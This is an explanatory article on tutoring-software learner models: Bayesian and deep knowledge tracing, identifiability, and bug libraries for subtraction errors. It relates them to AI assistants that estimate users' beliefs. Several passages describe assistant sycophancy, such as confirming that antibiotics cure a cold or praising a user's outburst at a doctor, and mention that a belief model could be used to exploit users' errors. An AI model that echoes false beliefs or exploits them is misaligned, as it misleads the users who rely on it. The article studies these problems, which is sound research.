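# What tutoring systems teach about AI assistants that model their users' beliefs

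## What is a learner model, and what would a model of a user's beliefs be?

A tutoring system is software that gives a student problems, responds to each answer or step, and adapts to an estimate of what the student knows. That estimate is the learner model, which much of the literature calls the "student model". The first such program, SCHOLAR, appeared in 1970 and held a question-and-answer dialogue about South American geography. Most later systems replaced conversation with coached practice, in which a student works through problems in algebra, physics, programming or electronics while the software comments and offers hints.

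AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude face a related problem when people ask them questions that rest on mistaken beliefs. An assistant can repeat the mistake, correct it or work around it. Developers could give an assistant its own version of a learner model, a running estimate of what its user believes. The estimate might help the assistant correct errors it would otherwise repeat, but it might also help the assistant, or whoever runs it, exploit them. Nobody has decades of experience with assistants of this kind, but developers have been building their closest relative, tutoring software, for about fifty years.

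### One student, one equation

*Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, 1997) divides the classic tutoring system into four parts: an interface where the student works, a store of subject knowledge, a learner model, and a module that chooses the instruction. To illustrate all four, suppose the interface shows 2x + 5 = 17 and asks the student for x.

The interface takes one line at a time, and the student types 2x = 12. The algebra tutor that Corbett and colleagues built stores its subject knowledge as if-then rules. One is roughly "if the goal is to solve for x and the equation has the form ax = b, then divide both sides by a." Suppose another rule removes the 5. The software applies its rules to the current equation to generate the allowed steps, then compares the student's line with them. 2x = 12 matches one, so the software accepts it. Then the student types x =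 10. No rule produces that line from 2x = 12, so the software rejects it.

Meanwhile, the system updates its learner model, which stores, for each rule, a probability that this student has learned it. The update calculation is called knowledge tracing. Here the system raises the probability for the subtraction rule because it accepted the line using that rule, and lowers the probability for the division rule because it rejected the other line.

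The teaching policy is the rule that decides what to say or set next, given the learner model and a goal. The algebra tutor marks the bad line as unrecognised but does not try to work out why the student wrote it. If the student asks for help, the tutor first restates the current goal, then describes in general terms how to reach it, then gives the exact step. After the problem ends, the tutor keeps setting problems from the same section until the estimated probability that the student knows each rule is close to 1. This policy is called mastery learning.

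It is important to distinguish the learner model from the teaching policy, which determines how the software uses that model. The algebra tutor uses its learner model to decide how much practice a student gets. SHERLOCK II, which taught Air Force technicians to find faults in electronic test equipment, also used its model to adjust hints. *Student Modelling* (VanLehn, 1987) lists further uses, such as deciding when to volunteer advice, writing a problem slightly beyond the student's reach, or phrasing an explanation in concepts the student already has. The stored estimate for the division rule could be the same in every case, and it does not determine what the software does with it or for whose benefit.

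### What a learner model can hold

VanLehn's chapter reviewed the roughly twenty learner-modelling systems that existed by 1987 and classified them along three dimensions. Later researchers have added better statistics, but this classification is still the clearest account of what a learner model can and cannot contain.

One dimension is the kind of difference between student and expert that the system can represent. The difference may be a missing conception, which is something the expert knows and the student does not, or a misconception, which is something only the student believes. The most common design, the overlay model, records only missing conceptions. VanLehn compares it to a sheet of paper with holes punched in it, laid over the expert's knowledge so that only part shows through. Some versions weight each item to allow for partial mastery. For the student above, an overlay would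 hold something like "division rule: probably not learned", but it would not record what the student did instead.

A bug library lets the learner model include errors as well as expert knowledge. Its designers list known errors, or bugs, and the software searches for the ones that would reproduce the student's answers when added to the expert's knowledge. Here it might select "subtracts the number in front of x instead of dividing by it". VanLehn points out that the list must be nearly complete. If a student has a bug that nobody listed, the software will try to fit the answers with some combination of other bugs and may get the diagnosis entirely wrong. A few experimental systems tried to solve this by assembling bugs from smaller parts, but someone still had to supply the parts.

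Another of VanLehn's dimensions is bandwidth, the amount and quality of information the system receives about what the student is doing. Diagnosis means working back from a problem and an answer to the knowledge that produced the answer, and often more than one explanation fits. Suppose the tutor receives only a student's final answer to 2x + 5 = 17, which is x = 10. The student may have reached 2x = 12 correctly and then subtracted 2 instead of dividing by it. Or the student may have added the 2 and the 5, written x + 7 = 17, and solved that correctly. These misconceptions call for different teaching, and the system can tell them apart if it also receives the intermediate lines.

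VanLehn places an approximation of the student's mental states above intermediate steps. The Lisp Tutor, which taught a programming language, tried to reach this level by having students pick their goals and strategies from menus as they worked. PROUST, another programming tutor, was at the lowest level because it received only the first complete program that a student submitted. VanLehn judged bandwidth perhaps the most important of the three dimensions because it does more than the others to determine which methods of diagnosis can work. Even the richest interface, however, cannot record mental states directly. *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn's later introduction to the field, distinguishes steps, which happen on the screen, from "learning events", which happen in the student's head, where no computer can observe them.

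The remaining dimension is the type of knowledge. Skills such as solving equations are procedural, and a tutor can often trace a wrong step to one faulty rule. Factual knowledge is declarative, and VanLehn rates it the hardest to diagnose, since a wrong answer may come from any of the many facts a person could have used. Most of what people tell an AI assistant is declarative.

### From a student's skills to a user's beliefs

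A user-belief model is an assistant's estimate of what a user believes. If a user writes, "I think antibiotics will clear up my cold", the estimate would include that belief, even though it is false because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The model is explicit if the assistant writes it down where someone can inspect it, and implicit if it exists only in the neural network's internal activity.

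The user's sentence has the lowest bandwidth on VanLehn's scale because it gives a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. The user may think that bacteria cause colds or that antibiotics kill viruses, or may have got better last winter while taking antibiotics. An overlay could record that the user lacks a fact about viruses, but to record the belief itself, the assistant needs something closer to a bug library. For a general-purpose assistant, that library would have to cover every subject people talk about. The assistant can, however, ask what the user means.

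Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, sketches an explicit version. The system keeps several hypotheses about a person's beliefs, goals and emotions, each with a degree of confidence, and revises them as evidence arrives. Two functions do the work:

- m(t+1) = U(m(t), E(t), s(t)), where m is the model of the user, E the new evidence and s the system's own internal state;
- a(t) = π(m(t), s(t), c(t)), where a is the action chosen and c the constraints of the context.

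U updates the model and π is the policy, so the formalism separates updating the model from choosing an action, as a tutoring system does. Gena's example is a robot that helps an elderly person with daily medication. The person hesitates and does not mention the pills. The robot considers three explanations (the person thinks the dose is already taken, has forgotten, or is avoiding the subject) and asks a tentative question without settling on one. The proposal is conceptual, and Gena reports no tests of whether a machine can do this well.

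Implicit user models already exist, at least for attributes far less specific than a belief about antibiotics. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dashboard that Chen and colleagues built in 2024. The dashboard applies simple classifiers to a chatbot's internal activity and displays what that activity encodes about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

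An assistant that answers the antibiotics message could represent three things, and they can come apart:

- what is true (antibiotics do nothing for a cold);
- what the user believes (that they work, held with the mild doubt of "I think");
- what the user wants from the reply (information, perhaps, or reassurance, or support for a plan to ask the doctor for a prescription).

Language models do not reliably distinguish what a user believes from what is true. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), the data scientist James Zou describes a user who tells ChatGPT that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction the user believes they use. The right answer is 10%, but the model instead explained that the figure is a myth. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) put questions of the form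 "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The correct answer is always yes, but accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false than when it was true.

The failure looks more like confusion about the task than an inability to do it. Across four similar verbs ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain"), the models confirmed a false belief 48.3% of the time, and adding one instruction not to fact-check raised that to 80.7%. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, and every test was a single exchange, so the size of the problem in current assistants is uncertain. The result still shows that a model can have the facts right and misreport what the user believes.

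Estimates of what the user wants are also separate from estimates of what the user believes. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) prompted models to score their users from 0 to 1 on traits such as being right, seeking validation and seeking information. In one test question, the user asked which First Lady had a spaniel called Millie and added, "I think the answer is Laura Bush but I'm really not sure". A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored this user 1.0 for seeking information and 0.2 for seeking validation. Another user could hold the same wrong belief but score low for seeking information and high for seeking validation.

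### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or echoing, means agreeing with or validating a user more than the evidence warrants. Factual sycophancy is sycophancy about a checkable claim. For example, an assistant is factually sycophantic if it answers the antibiotics message with "Yes, a short course should sort that out" to match the user's opinion. Researchers usually look for a change of answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to change a factual answer in response to the user's opinion. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) counts conversations in which a model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it.

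Social sycophancy concerns the user's conduct or self-image. Suppose the same user adds, "My doctor refused me a prescription, so I shouted at her. Fair enough, surely?" The user can't look up the answer to that question. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines this form as excessive preservation of "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the positive self-image that a person tries to maintain in an interaction. An assistant can preserve face by praising the outburst. It can also preserve face by ignoring the outburst and offering tips on dealing with unreasonable doctors, which accepts the user's framing without explicitly agreeing with it.

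Friendliness does not count as sycophancy under either heading. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that requires three conditions: the user gives a cue such as a stated belief, the reply moves towards the cue, and the move makes the reply a worse guide to the truth. Under this test, "Colds are miserable, but antibiotics won't shorten this one" is ordinary kindness. The third condition also distinguishes repeating a user's belief from learning from the user. Taken literally, the definition in *Claim Framing* would count a model as sycophantic for dropping a wrong answer because the user gave good evidence for the right one, whereas Li and colleagues treat that as appropriate updating. They have tried their test on only 48 items, and judgements about the third condition will often be open to dispute.

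An assistant could estimate the user's belief about antibiotics perfectly and still echo it if its policy favours agreement. Better modelling removes one possible cause of sycophancy, not knowing what the user thinks, but it doesn't change the policy.

### Where the comparison with tutoring is weak

A tutoring system works within an agreed syllabus. Its designers know in advance which rules matter and can list many of the likely errors, and they can set repeated problems on the same skill until the estimate of the student's skill settles. An assistant has no such list, and a user may mention antibiotics only once, in passing, which leaves the model with a single piece of evidence that carries little information.

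Tutoring systems also have known right answers, or at least answers that somebody has the authority to set. VanLehn counts a step as incorrect if it conflicts with the tutor's current teaching objectives. Even so, the instructors behind the original SHERLOCK disagreed about which repairs were correct, because two Air Force bases put different values on a technician's time and on the cost of spare parts. The designers had the software explain the trade-off and add that some experts would act differently. The antibiotics question resembles a tutoring problem because it has a firm answer. The question about shouting at the doctor has no firm answer, and requests for personal advice are among the most common uses of these assistants.

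Tutors and assistants also differ in their declared aim. A student who uses an algebra tutor has agreed, or their school has agreed for them, to have their beliefs about algebra changed. Someone who dictates notes to an assistant or wants comfort from it may not have agreed to any such change, and Nguyen and Salim warn that assistants in these settings may correct statements the user only wanted recorded. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues found that people expect objective information more often from an AI than from another person when the question is the same. This narrows the difference, but expecting accurate answers does not amount to consenting to instruction.

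Tutoring researchers have a syllabus and an answer key, so they can measure success by an unaided test, which students take afterwards without the software. They usually report the result as an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. At an effect size of 2, about 98% of the tutored students would score above the comparison group's average. Users of a general assistant don't take such a test, so it is much harder to get equally good evidence about changes in their beliefs.

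Most of the evidence on tutoring systems comes from software that hardly converses. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) describes most existing systems as essentially interactive and adaptive problem sets. Tutors built on language models now hold open dialogues with students, which makes them much more like a general assistant, but Vanacore and colleagues found very few thorough studies of whether they work.

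## How do tutoring systems estimate what a student knows, and how accurately?

Two procedures produce the probabilities in the algebra tutor's learner model. Model tracing identifies the rule behind each step a student takes, and knowledge tracing uses these observations to estimate whether the student has learned the rule. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built both into tutors for programming and school mathematics. By the 1999–2000 school year, about 150 American schools were using the researchers' mathematics courses.

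### Model tracing

Model tracing starts when a student chooses where to work, such as a cell in a worksheet or an empty slot in a program. The software links each place to a goal, such as finding the height of a cannonball after five seconds, and uses its rules to work out which actions are acceptable for that goal. Many problems have several correct routes to the answer, and the tutor can follow any of them because it works out the acceptable actions again at every step.

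If the student's action matches one generated by the tutor's rules, the tutor credits the student with knowing the rule that generated it. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes this as an assumption, and it can be wrong. A student might get from 2x + 5 = 17 to 2x = 12 by understanding that both sides must change equally or by copying the pattern of the previous problem, and the tutor credits the same rule in both cases.

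A rejected step gives the tutor even less information, because the tutor does not diagnose the error. Knowledge tracing therefore receives only a series of right and wrong answers for each rule.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The standard form of knowledge tracing is called Bayesian because it revises its estimate with Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It assumes that a student either has learned a rule or has not, with nothing in between, and that nobody forgets a rule once they have learned it. The software cannot see which of the two states a student is in. Four probabilities connect the states to the answers:

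- Initial knowledge, L₀, is the chance that the student knew the rule before starting.
- Learning, T, is the chance that a student who does not know the rule learns it at any one attempt.
- Slip, S, is the chance that a student who knows the rule gets the step wrong anyway.
- Guess, G, is the chance that a student who does not know the rule gets the step right anyway.

Developers set these four probabilities in advance, separately for each rule, by fitting them to records from a representative group of students. The Carnegie Mellon tutors then adjust all four for each student. Each section of the course opens with a fixed set of problems, and the tutor raises or lowers the probabilities based on the student's errors so far before it sets the amount of further practice.

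Suppose L is the current probability that the student knows the rule. After each answer, the tutor first asks how likely that answer would be in each state:

- after a right answer, L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G];
- after a wrong answer, L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)].

It then adds the chance that the student learned the rule during the attempt, so the new estimate is L′ + (1 − L′)T. The same four numbers can also be used to predict the next answer. The probability that it will be right is L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G, because a student can get it right either by knowing the rule and not slipping or by not knowing it and guessing correctly.

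Take a rule with initial knowledge 0.3, learning 0.1, slip 0.1 and guess 0.2. The student's first answer is right. The chance of knowing the rule and applying it correctly was 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance of not knowing it and guessing was 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Knowledge therefore accounts for 0.27 out of 0.41, or about 0.66. Learning adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which brings the estimate to 0.69. Continuing in the same way gives these figures:

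| Answers so far | Probability that the student knows the rule | Probability that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Right | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Right, right | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Right, right, right | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Right, wrong | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The usual threshold for mastery is 0.95, so three right answers in a row are enough. A wrong answer after the first right one returns the estimate almost exactly to its starting value, so the student needs three more right answers to pass. If the wrong answer comes first and the right one second, the estimate ends at 0.49 instead of 0.30, because the more recent answer counts for more.

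The two probability columns give the chance that the student knows the rule and the chance that the next answer will be right. After three right answers, these are 98% and 89%. The second can't rise above 90%, because a slip rate of 0.1 means that a student who knows the rule still has a 10% chance of answering wrong.

The formulas also give poor estimates if the four numbers are badly chosen. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, showed that slip and guess must add up to less than 1. If they add up to more, a right answer lowers the estimate and a wrong answer raises it. Even with sensible numbers, the estimate can't fall all the way to zero, because the model assumes that every attempt may teach the rule. In the example above, the estimated chance that a student knows the rule never falls below 11%, even if the student gets every answer wrong.

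### How well the estimates predicted test scores

Albert Corbett and John Anderson, who introduced the method, published a series of studies in 1995 comparing its forecasts with students' results on separate tests. In the last study, as Corbett and colleagues recount, 25 students worked through five sections of a course in the programming language Lisp. Each did 38 required problems and then extra ones, 29 on average, until the estimate for every rule reached the threshold. The students took cumulative tests after the first, fourth and fifth sections.

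| Test | Predicted average score | Actual average score | Correlation across students |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Second | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The three predicted averages are close to the real ones, though all are 5 to 8 percentage points too high. But predicting an average accurately is fairly easy, because software could do it by making the same forecast for every student, without using any information about individual students.

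The correlations are a harder test, because they show whether students with higher forecasts got higher scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that every rise in the forecast came with a proportional rise in the score, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. Only the third result is clearly distinguishable from chance. Corbett and colleagues point out that the first test was easy and that scores on it varied little, which left few differences to predict. Even the correlation of 0.66 means that the forecasts account for a little under half of the variation in scores, and that figure is imprecise because the sample had only 25 students.

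The conditions were also about as favourable as a learner model is likely to get. The tutor saw every step, its designers had written out every rule, and the tests covered what the students had just practised. The estimates were useful, since practising to the threshold raised scores compared with doing only the required problems. But they predicted the class's performance much more accurately than an individual student's.

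### Rules that worked only inside the tutor

Two follow-up studies looked for the reason the forecasts were too high. Students who fell short of their forecasts spent longer on the test than the others, which suggests they had not stopped trying when they reached it. Forgetting does not seem to explain the high forecasts either, because the size of the error was unrelated to the order in which students had covered the material, and so to how long they had had to forget it.

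The remaining explanation was that some students had learned the wrong rules, which worked well enough on the tutor's problems but not on the test. The tutor displayed its estimates in a "skill meter" that ticked off each rule as the student mastered it, so a student could choose steps using a rule such as "use an operator that isn't ticked yet". Model tracing would accept the step and credit the student with the proper rule.

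Students who had not understood the underlying facts about Lisp were the most likely to pick up rules like this. The researchers measured that factual knowledge separately, rather than through the tutor's observations of students solving problems. The lower a student's factual score, the more the tutor tended to overestimate their test result (a correlation of −0.63). When the researchers added the factual scores to the learner model for a group of 16 students, the correlation between forecast and result on the third test rose from 0.57 to 0.81.

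A later experiment showed that the tutor's estimate could miss differences in what students had learned. Eighteen students used the standard Lisp tutor, and 21 used a version that gave extra feedback about the facts. Both groups practised the same rules until their estimated mastery reached the same threshold, which took almost the same number of problems, 39.8 and 38.7 on average. On the test, the first group averaged 86% and the second 96%.

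Estimates also go wrong because of how designers divide a subject into rules. In one lesson in the algebra tutor, each problem asked students twice to work out a height by putting a given time into a quadratic expression. Students made fewer errors on the second question, where they could repeat what they had just done, and more again on the first question of the next problem. Treating all the questions as practice of a single rule made students appear to learn twice as fast. When Corbett and colleagues did this, they estimated the chance of learning the rule at each attempt as 0.44, compared with 0.22 when they used only the first question in each problem.

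### Logistic models

Bayesian knowledge tracing allows only two states, known and unknown. Logistic models instead use a score that can rise or fall by any amount. They convert the score x into a probability with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which gives 0.5 when x is 0, about 0.88 when x is 2 and about 0.12 when x is −2.

The approach comes from academic testing, as Pavlik, Eglington and Harrell-Williams (2020), in *Logistic Knowledge Tracing*, explain in their history of it. The simplest version, item response theory, sets x equal to the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. That works for an exam, where nobody expects students to improve between questions, but not for a tutor. Later researchers therefore added terms for practice. In performance factors analysis, the best known of these models, the probability of a right answer on a skill is

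p(right) = σ(β + γc + ρf),

where β reflects how easy the skill is, c and f count the student's earlier right and wrong answers on it, and γ and ρ are the amounts that each right or wrong answer adds. Suppose β is −0.4, γ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1. A new student has a 40% chance of answering correctly, which rises to 75% after three right answers. One right and one wrong answer give 55% in either order, because the formula only counts them. Some later versions give recent answers more weight.

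In *Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, Logistic Models, and Beyond*, Pelánek suggests that it is more natural to model learning as gradual change when students memorise facts such as vocabulary, and that a jump from unknown to known fits narrow skills that depend on understanding something. Pelánek also notes that researchers often choose one of the two families of models without giving a reason.

### Neural models

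Deep knowledge tracing, which Chris Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, makes hardly any assumptions about learning. It uses a recurrent neural network, which processes a student's answers one at a time and carries a summary forward. Each answer is encoded as the question and whether the student got it right. After each answer, the network updates its summary, a list of perhaps 200 numbers, and outputs the probability that the student would answer each question in the bank correctly. Its developers do not build in assumptions about slips or guesses, or even that practice tends to help. The network learns whatever patterns in past students' records improve its predictions.

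The drawback is that no number in the summary has a specific meaning. A Bayesian learner model can estimate the probability that a student knows the division rule. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) points out that deep knowledge tracing originally predicted only whether a student would answer correctly, with no estimate for any skill that a teacher could name. Pelánek adds that a complex model can predict well even if its skill estimate sometimes falls after a right answer, which would confuse a student who could see the estimate.

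### What AUC measures

Researchers usually compare these models by AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the chance that the model gave a student's right answer a higher probability of being right than it gave a wrong answer, when both answers are picked at random. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Raising all of a model's probabilities by the same amount does not change its AUC, so AUC would not reveal the overestimate in the Lisp studies. Gervet, Schneider and colleagues raise this problem in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* and report that even the best models' probabilities were severely biased on some datasets. Such bias matters a great deal for a tutor that moves students on at a probability of 0.95.

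### Which models predict best

In early results, deep knowledge tracing far outperformed the Bayesian model. Its developers reported a 25% gain in AUC. On data from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) reports an AUC above 0.80 for the network and 0.67 for the Bayesian model.

Much of the gap disappeared when other researchers checked the results. Xiong and colleagues (2016) found that the public dataset contained duplicate rows and that the network's developers had misunderstood its format. In *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (2016), Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer gave the Bayesian model some of the network's flexibility by adding extensions that earlier researchers had proposed, including forgetting and differences between students. The extended model performed as well as the network. They concluded that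 the network had not learned a new way of representing knowledge.

Gervet and colleagues made the most careful comparison, running the main types of model on nine datasets. A logistic model with well-chosen inputs had the highest AUC on four datasets, and deep knowledge tracing had the highest on the other five. The highest AUC on each dataset ranged from 0.73 to 0.86. Where deep knowledge tracing led, it usually beat the logistic model by between 0.007 and 0.029. Its one large lead, 0.056, was on a dataset that included students' repeated attempts at the same question, and it shrank to 0.016 when the researchers kept only first attempts. Deep knowledge tracing did best with a lot of data, and on the largest dataset it overtook the logistic model only after about a million answers.

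In other comparisons, too, no design was best everywhere. Pavlik and colleagues fitted twelve logistic models to six datasets and found that none was best overall. *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (Sarsa, Leinonen and Hellas, 2021) rebuilt several neural models from published descriptions and tested them on seven datasets. The neural models usually beat the older ones, though often by little, and very simple baselines sometimes beat them on plain accuracy. In *Assessing the Performance of Online* (2021), richer inputs raised the average AUC of logistic models on four datasets from 0.767 to 0.808, higher than that of the best neural models. Neural models also tend to score close to one another. In the benchmark *pyKT* (2022), nine scored between 0.70 and 0.73 on the same ASSISTments data.

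Progress since then has been steady but modest. *DIKT* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of about two percentage points of AUC on three datasets. A larger gain would need information missing from the records, which show whether each answer was right or wrong but not whether the student slipped, guessed, got distracted or asked a friend for help.

### Language models as predictors

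Most of the models above identify a question only by its number. A language model can also use the question's text, which should help when a question or a student is new. Lee, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Can Do Knowledge Tracing*, trained small language models to fill in a hidden "correct" or "incorrect" after the text of each question. On 5.5 million answers from third-grade mathematics, the best of them reached an AUC of 0.85, against 0.82 for the best conventional neural model. On a database course with only 167,000 answers, the conventional model did better, with 0.80 against 0.76. Using the text helped most at the beginning, when the system had few records to learn from. *HISE-KT* (2025) combines a language model with a graph that links students, questions and skills, and it outperformed the neural models it was compared with on all four datasets.

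Language models do much worse without training on student records. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) gave several language models a student's earlier answers in a prompt and asked whether the next one would be right. Most of the paper's authors work at the education company Eedi. Specialised knowledge-tracing models were accurate 72% to 73% of the time. The prompted language models ranged from 34% to 67%, and the lowest-scoring one often failed to answer in the required format. Students in the data got 66.5% of questions right, so software that always predicted "right" would have been about as accurate as the best prompted model.

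*FoundationalASSIST* (2026) found similar results with four larger open models, including one with 120 billion parameters. Their AUC was between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than chance. They correctly predicted the exact answer a student would give 36% to 44% of the time.

Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026, which may do better. The comparison was also uneven, because the specialised models had learned from 512,000 answers by other students on the same platform. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained the weakest language model on such records, its accuracy rose from 34% to 71%. Much of what looks like knowledge of an individual student is knowledge of how students in general do on each question. Even the best specialised model was only about six percentage points more accurate than always predicting "right".

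### Same predictions, different knowledge

A model that predicts a student's answers well can still be wrong about what the student knows. Beck and Chang (2007) showed this in *Identifiability* with three sets of parameter values for Bayesian knowledge tracing. All three have a learning rate of 0.1 and a slip rate of 0.05, but they differ in how many students know the skill at the start and how often students who don't know it guess correctly. The last two columns are calculated from the model's formulas.

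| Initial knowledge | Guess | Predicted right answers, at the start and after five attempts | Students who know the skill after five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.00 | 53%, 70% | 74% |
| 0.36 | 0.30 | 53%, 70% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 53%, 70% | 42% |

The predictions also match at every later attempt. A class where many students know the skill and nobody guesses produces the same share of right answers as a class where almost nobody knows it and guessing is easy. Van de Sande later showed that the predicted share of right answers after j attempts is 1 − S − A(1 − T)^j, where A = (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀). Initial knowledge and guessing affect the curve only through A, so a higher value of one can make up for a lower value of the other.

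The choice of set affects students, because by Beck and Chang's count, reaching mastery takes 24 attempts with the first set and 32 with the third. The difference can be far greater in real data. Beck and Chang fitted the model in two ways to records from 360 children, most aged six to eight, who had read aloud to a program called the Reading Tutor. One fit started from reasonable expectations about how children learn words, and the other did not. The two fits predicted new answers almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.620 and 0.614. But a child would need 16 attempts to master the word "Rome" according to the first fit, and 5,306 according to the second.

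Beck and Chang called this the identifiability problem, because the data cannot identify the correct numbers. Van de Sande later showed that the sets tie exactly only on averages over many students. All four numbers affect the predictions for an individual student's sequence of right and wrong answers. If a student gets the first question right, the first set in the table gives a 95% chance of another right answer, because guessing is impossible under that set and the student must know the skill. The second set gives 74%, and the third gives 58%. Enough individual sequences will therefore show which set is closest. *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) also concludes that, under mild conditions, the data are enough to determine the numbers.

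Doroudi and Brunskill argue that the real problem is that the best-fitting values may not make sense for what they are supposed to measure. For example, the "slip" rate can come out so high that students who know a skill usually get it wrong. This can happen if people do not learn in the way the model assumes. When they simulated students' answers with other models of learning and fitted the Bayesian model to them, they got meaningless values like these. More data would not help, because the problem comes from the model's assumptions. In a later paper, *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (2019), they showed that such mistaken assumptions can also make a tutor treat some groups of students less fairly than others.

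The ambiguity also persists in practice. *StanBKT* (2026), a software package for fitting the Bayesian model, lists it among the reasons to estimate a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) presents a different model, for which it is possible to prove which observations would be enough to determine the parameters. However, this model predicts less accurately than deep knowledge tracing on all three datasets tested.

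### Predicting an answer and knowing a belief

Whether this matters depends on what the estimate is used for. Pelánek thinks a tutor can often choose the next problem well enough from predictions alone, and that the underlying numbers matter more when students see their own learner model. That seems right for a tutor that only has to choose questions of suitable difficulty. It is less convincing for mastery learning, where the tutor compares the mastery threshold with the probability that the student knows the skill, not with the predicted chance that the next answer is correct.

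A model can predict students' answers well without capturing much of what they know or think. Gervet and colleagues found that on most of their datasets, giving a model data on which skills each question tests added little to its accuracy. They also suspect that the neural network gained part of its advantage from the fixed order of the questions, since a mistake on the first question in a block may be a good sign of mistakes on the rest. Such patterns improve predictions but don't show why the student made the mistake.

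Wu and colleagues describe a case in which the reason for a wrong answer matters. Two students fail an exercise that needs two skills, each because they lack a different one. Wu and colleagues' model multiplies a separate probability for each skill. If one student has a 90% chance on the first skill and 50% on the second, and the other has the reverse, the model gives both a 45% chance of solving the exercise, even though they need different lessons.

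The studies that came closest to checking a student's actual knowledge used evidence other than the answers students gave the tutor. The Lisp researchers gave a separate test of facts. Beck and Chang checked whether their estimates of children's initial knowledge were higher, as they should be, for words that are common in English. Word frequency explained 16% of the variation in those estimates in the fit that started from reasonable expectations, compared with 1% in the other fit. This difference was much clearer than the difference in AUCs.

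An assistant that models its user's beliefs can predict the user's next message, much as a tutoring system predicts a student's next answer. It might correctly predict that the user who wants antibiotics for a cold will ask how to get a prescription. That prediction would be equally accurate whether the user is wrong about what causes colds or about what antibiotics do, but the two errors need different corrections.

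## Can a tutor tell what a student wrongly believes?

Knowledge tracing can show that a student has probably not learned a rule, but not what the student does instead. To find that out, a tutor has to diagnose the error. The classic automatic method is the bug library, and its best-documented use is in subtraction.

### Diagnosing a subtraction error

Suppose a student works out 283 − 119 and writes 176 instead of 164. The student may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column, regardless of which is on top. This gives 9 − 3 = 6 in the units column and, with no borrowing, 8 − 1 = 7 in the tens and 2 − 1 = 1 in the hundreds. Ben Zeev, who has written about students' mathematical errors, describes this "smaller-from-larger" bug as frequent.

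If the next problem is 289 − 113, the same student gets it right. No bottom digit is larger than the digit above it, so the faulty and correct methods both give 176. A tutor who set only problems of this kind would never discover the bug.

Knowing a student's bug lets a teacher predict much more than an estimate of mastery does. According to *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980), to say that a student has a bug is to predict which problems the student will get wrong and every digit of the wrong answers. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) gives the example of a student who skips over zeros when borrowing. A teacher who knows only that this student has trouble borrowing from zero would expect a wrong answer to 305 − 117. A teacher who knows the bug can predict that the student will answer 98 instead of 188, and will get 315 − 117 right.

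### The Debuggy library

Richard Burton's program Debuggy searched for the bugs that would reproduce a student's answers to a whole subtraction test. Its library held 104 bugs, which VanLehn says came from analyzing several thousand tests by hand. The software picked out tests with errors that no known bug could explain, and researchers then checked these by hand for new bugs. By 1980 Brown and VanLehn had reported that few new bugs were turning up.

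Many students have several bugs at once, and the bugs interact, so the software can't just add up the symptoms of each one. Suppose a student has the smaller-from-larger bug and also writes 0 in any column where the top digit is 0. On 50 − 28, the second bug makes the student write 0 in the units column, giving 30. On 712 − 56, the second bug alone would cause an error, because borrowing for the units column turns the 1 in the tens column into a 0. But a student with both bugs never borrows, so the 0 never appears and the answer is 744.

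An earlier program, Buggy, worked out in advance the answers that each of about 3,000 pairs of its 55 bugs would produce. But some students had four bugs, and covering every set of four would have meant about nine million combinations. Debuggy instead started with perhaps ten bugs that each explained some of the student's answers. It combined these in pairs, kept the combinations that fitted best, and repeated the process until the fit stopped improving. Diagnosis also has to allow for slips that no bug causes, such as writing 3 for 9 − 5.

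A subtraction example illustrates VanLehn's warning about unlisted bugs. Suppose the library lacked smaller-from-larger, the bug of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and a student with that bug wrote 50 − 28 = 38 and 80 − 4 = 84. Another known bug, writing the bottom digit whenever the top digit is 0, fits both answers. The software would report that bug with no sign of an error, and would predict that the student can do 283 − 119, though the student would answer 176.

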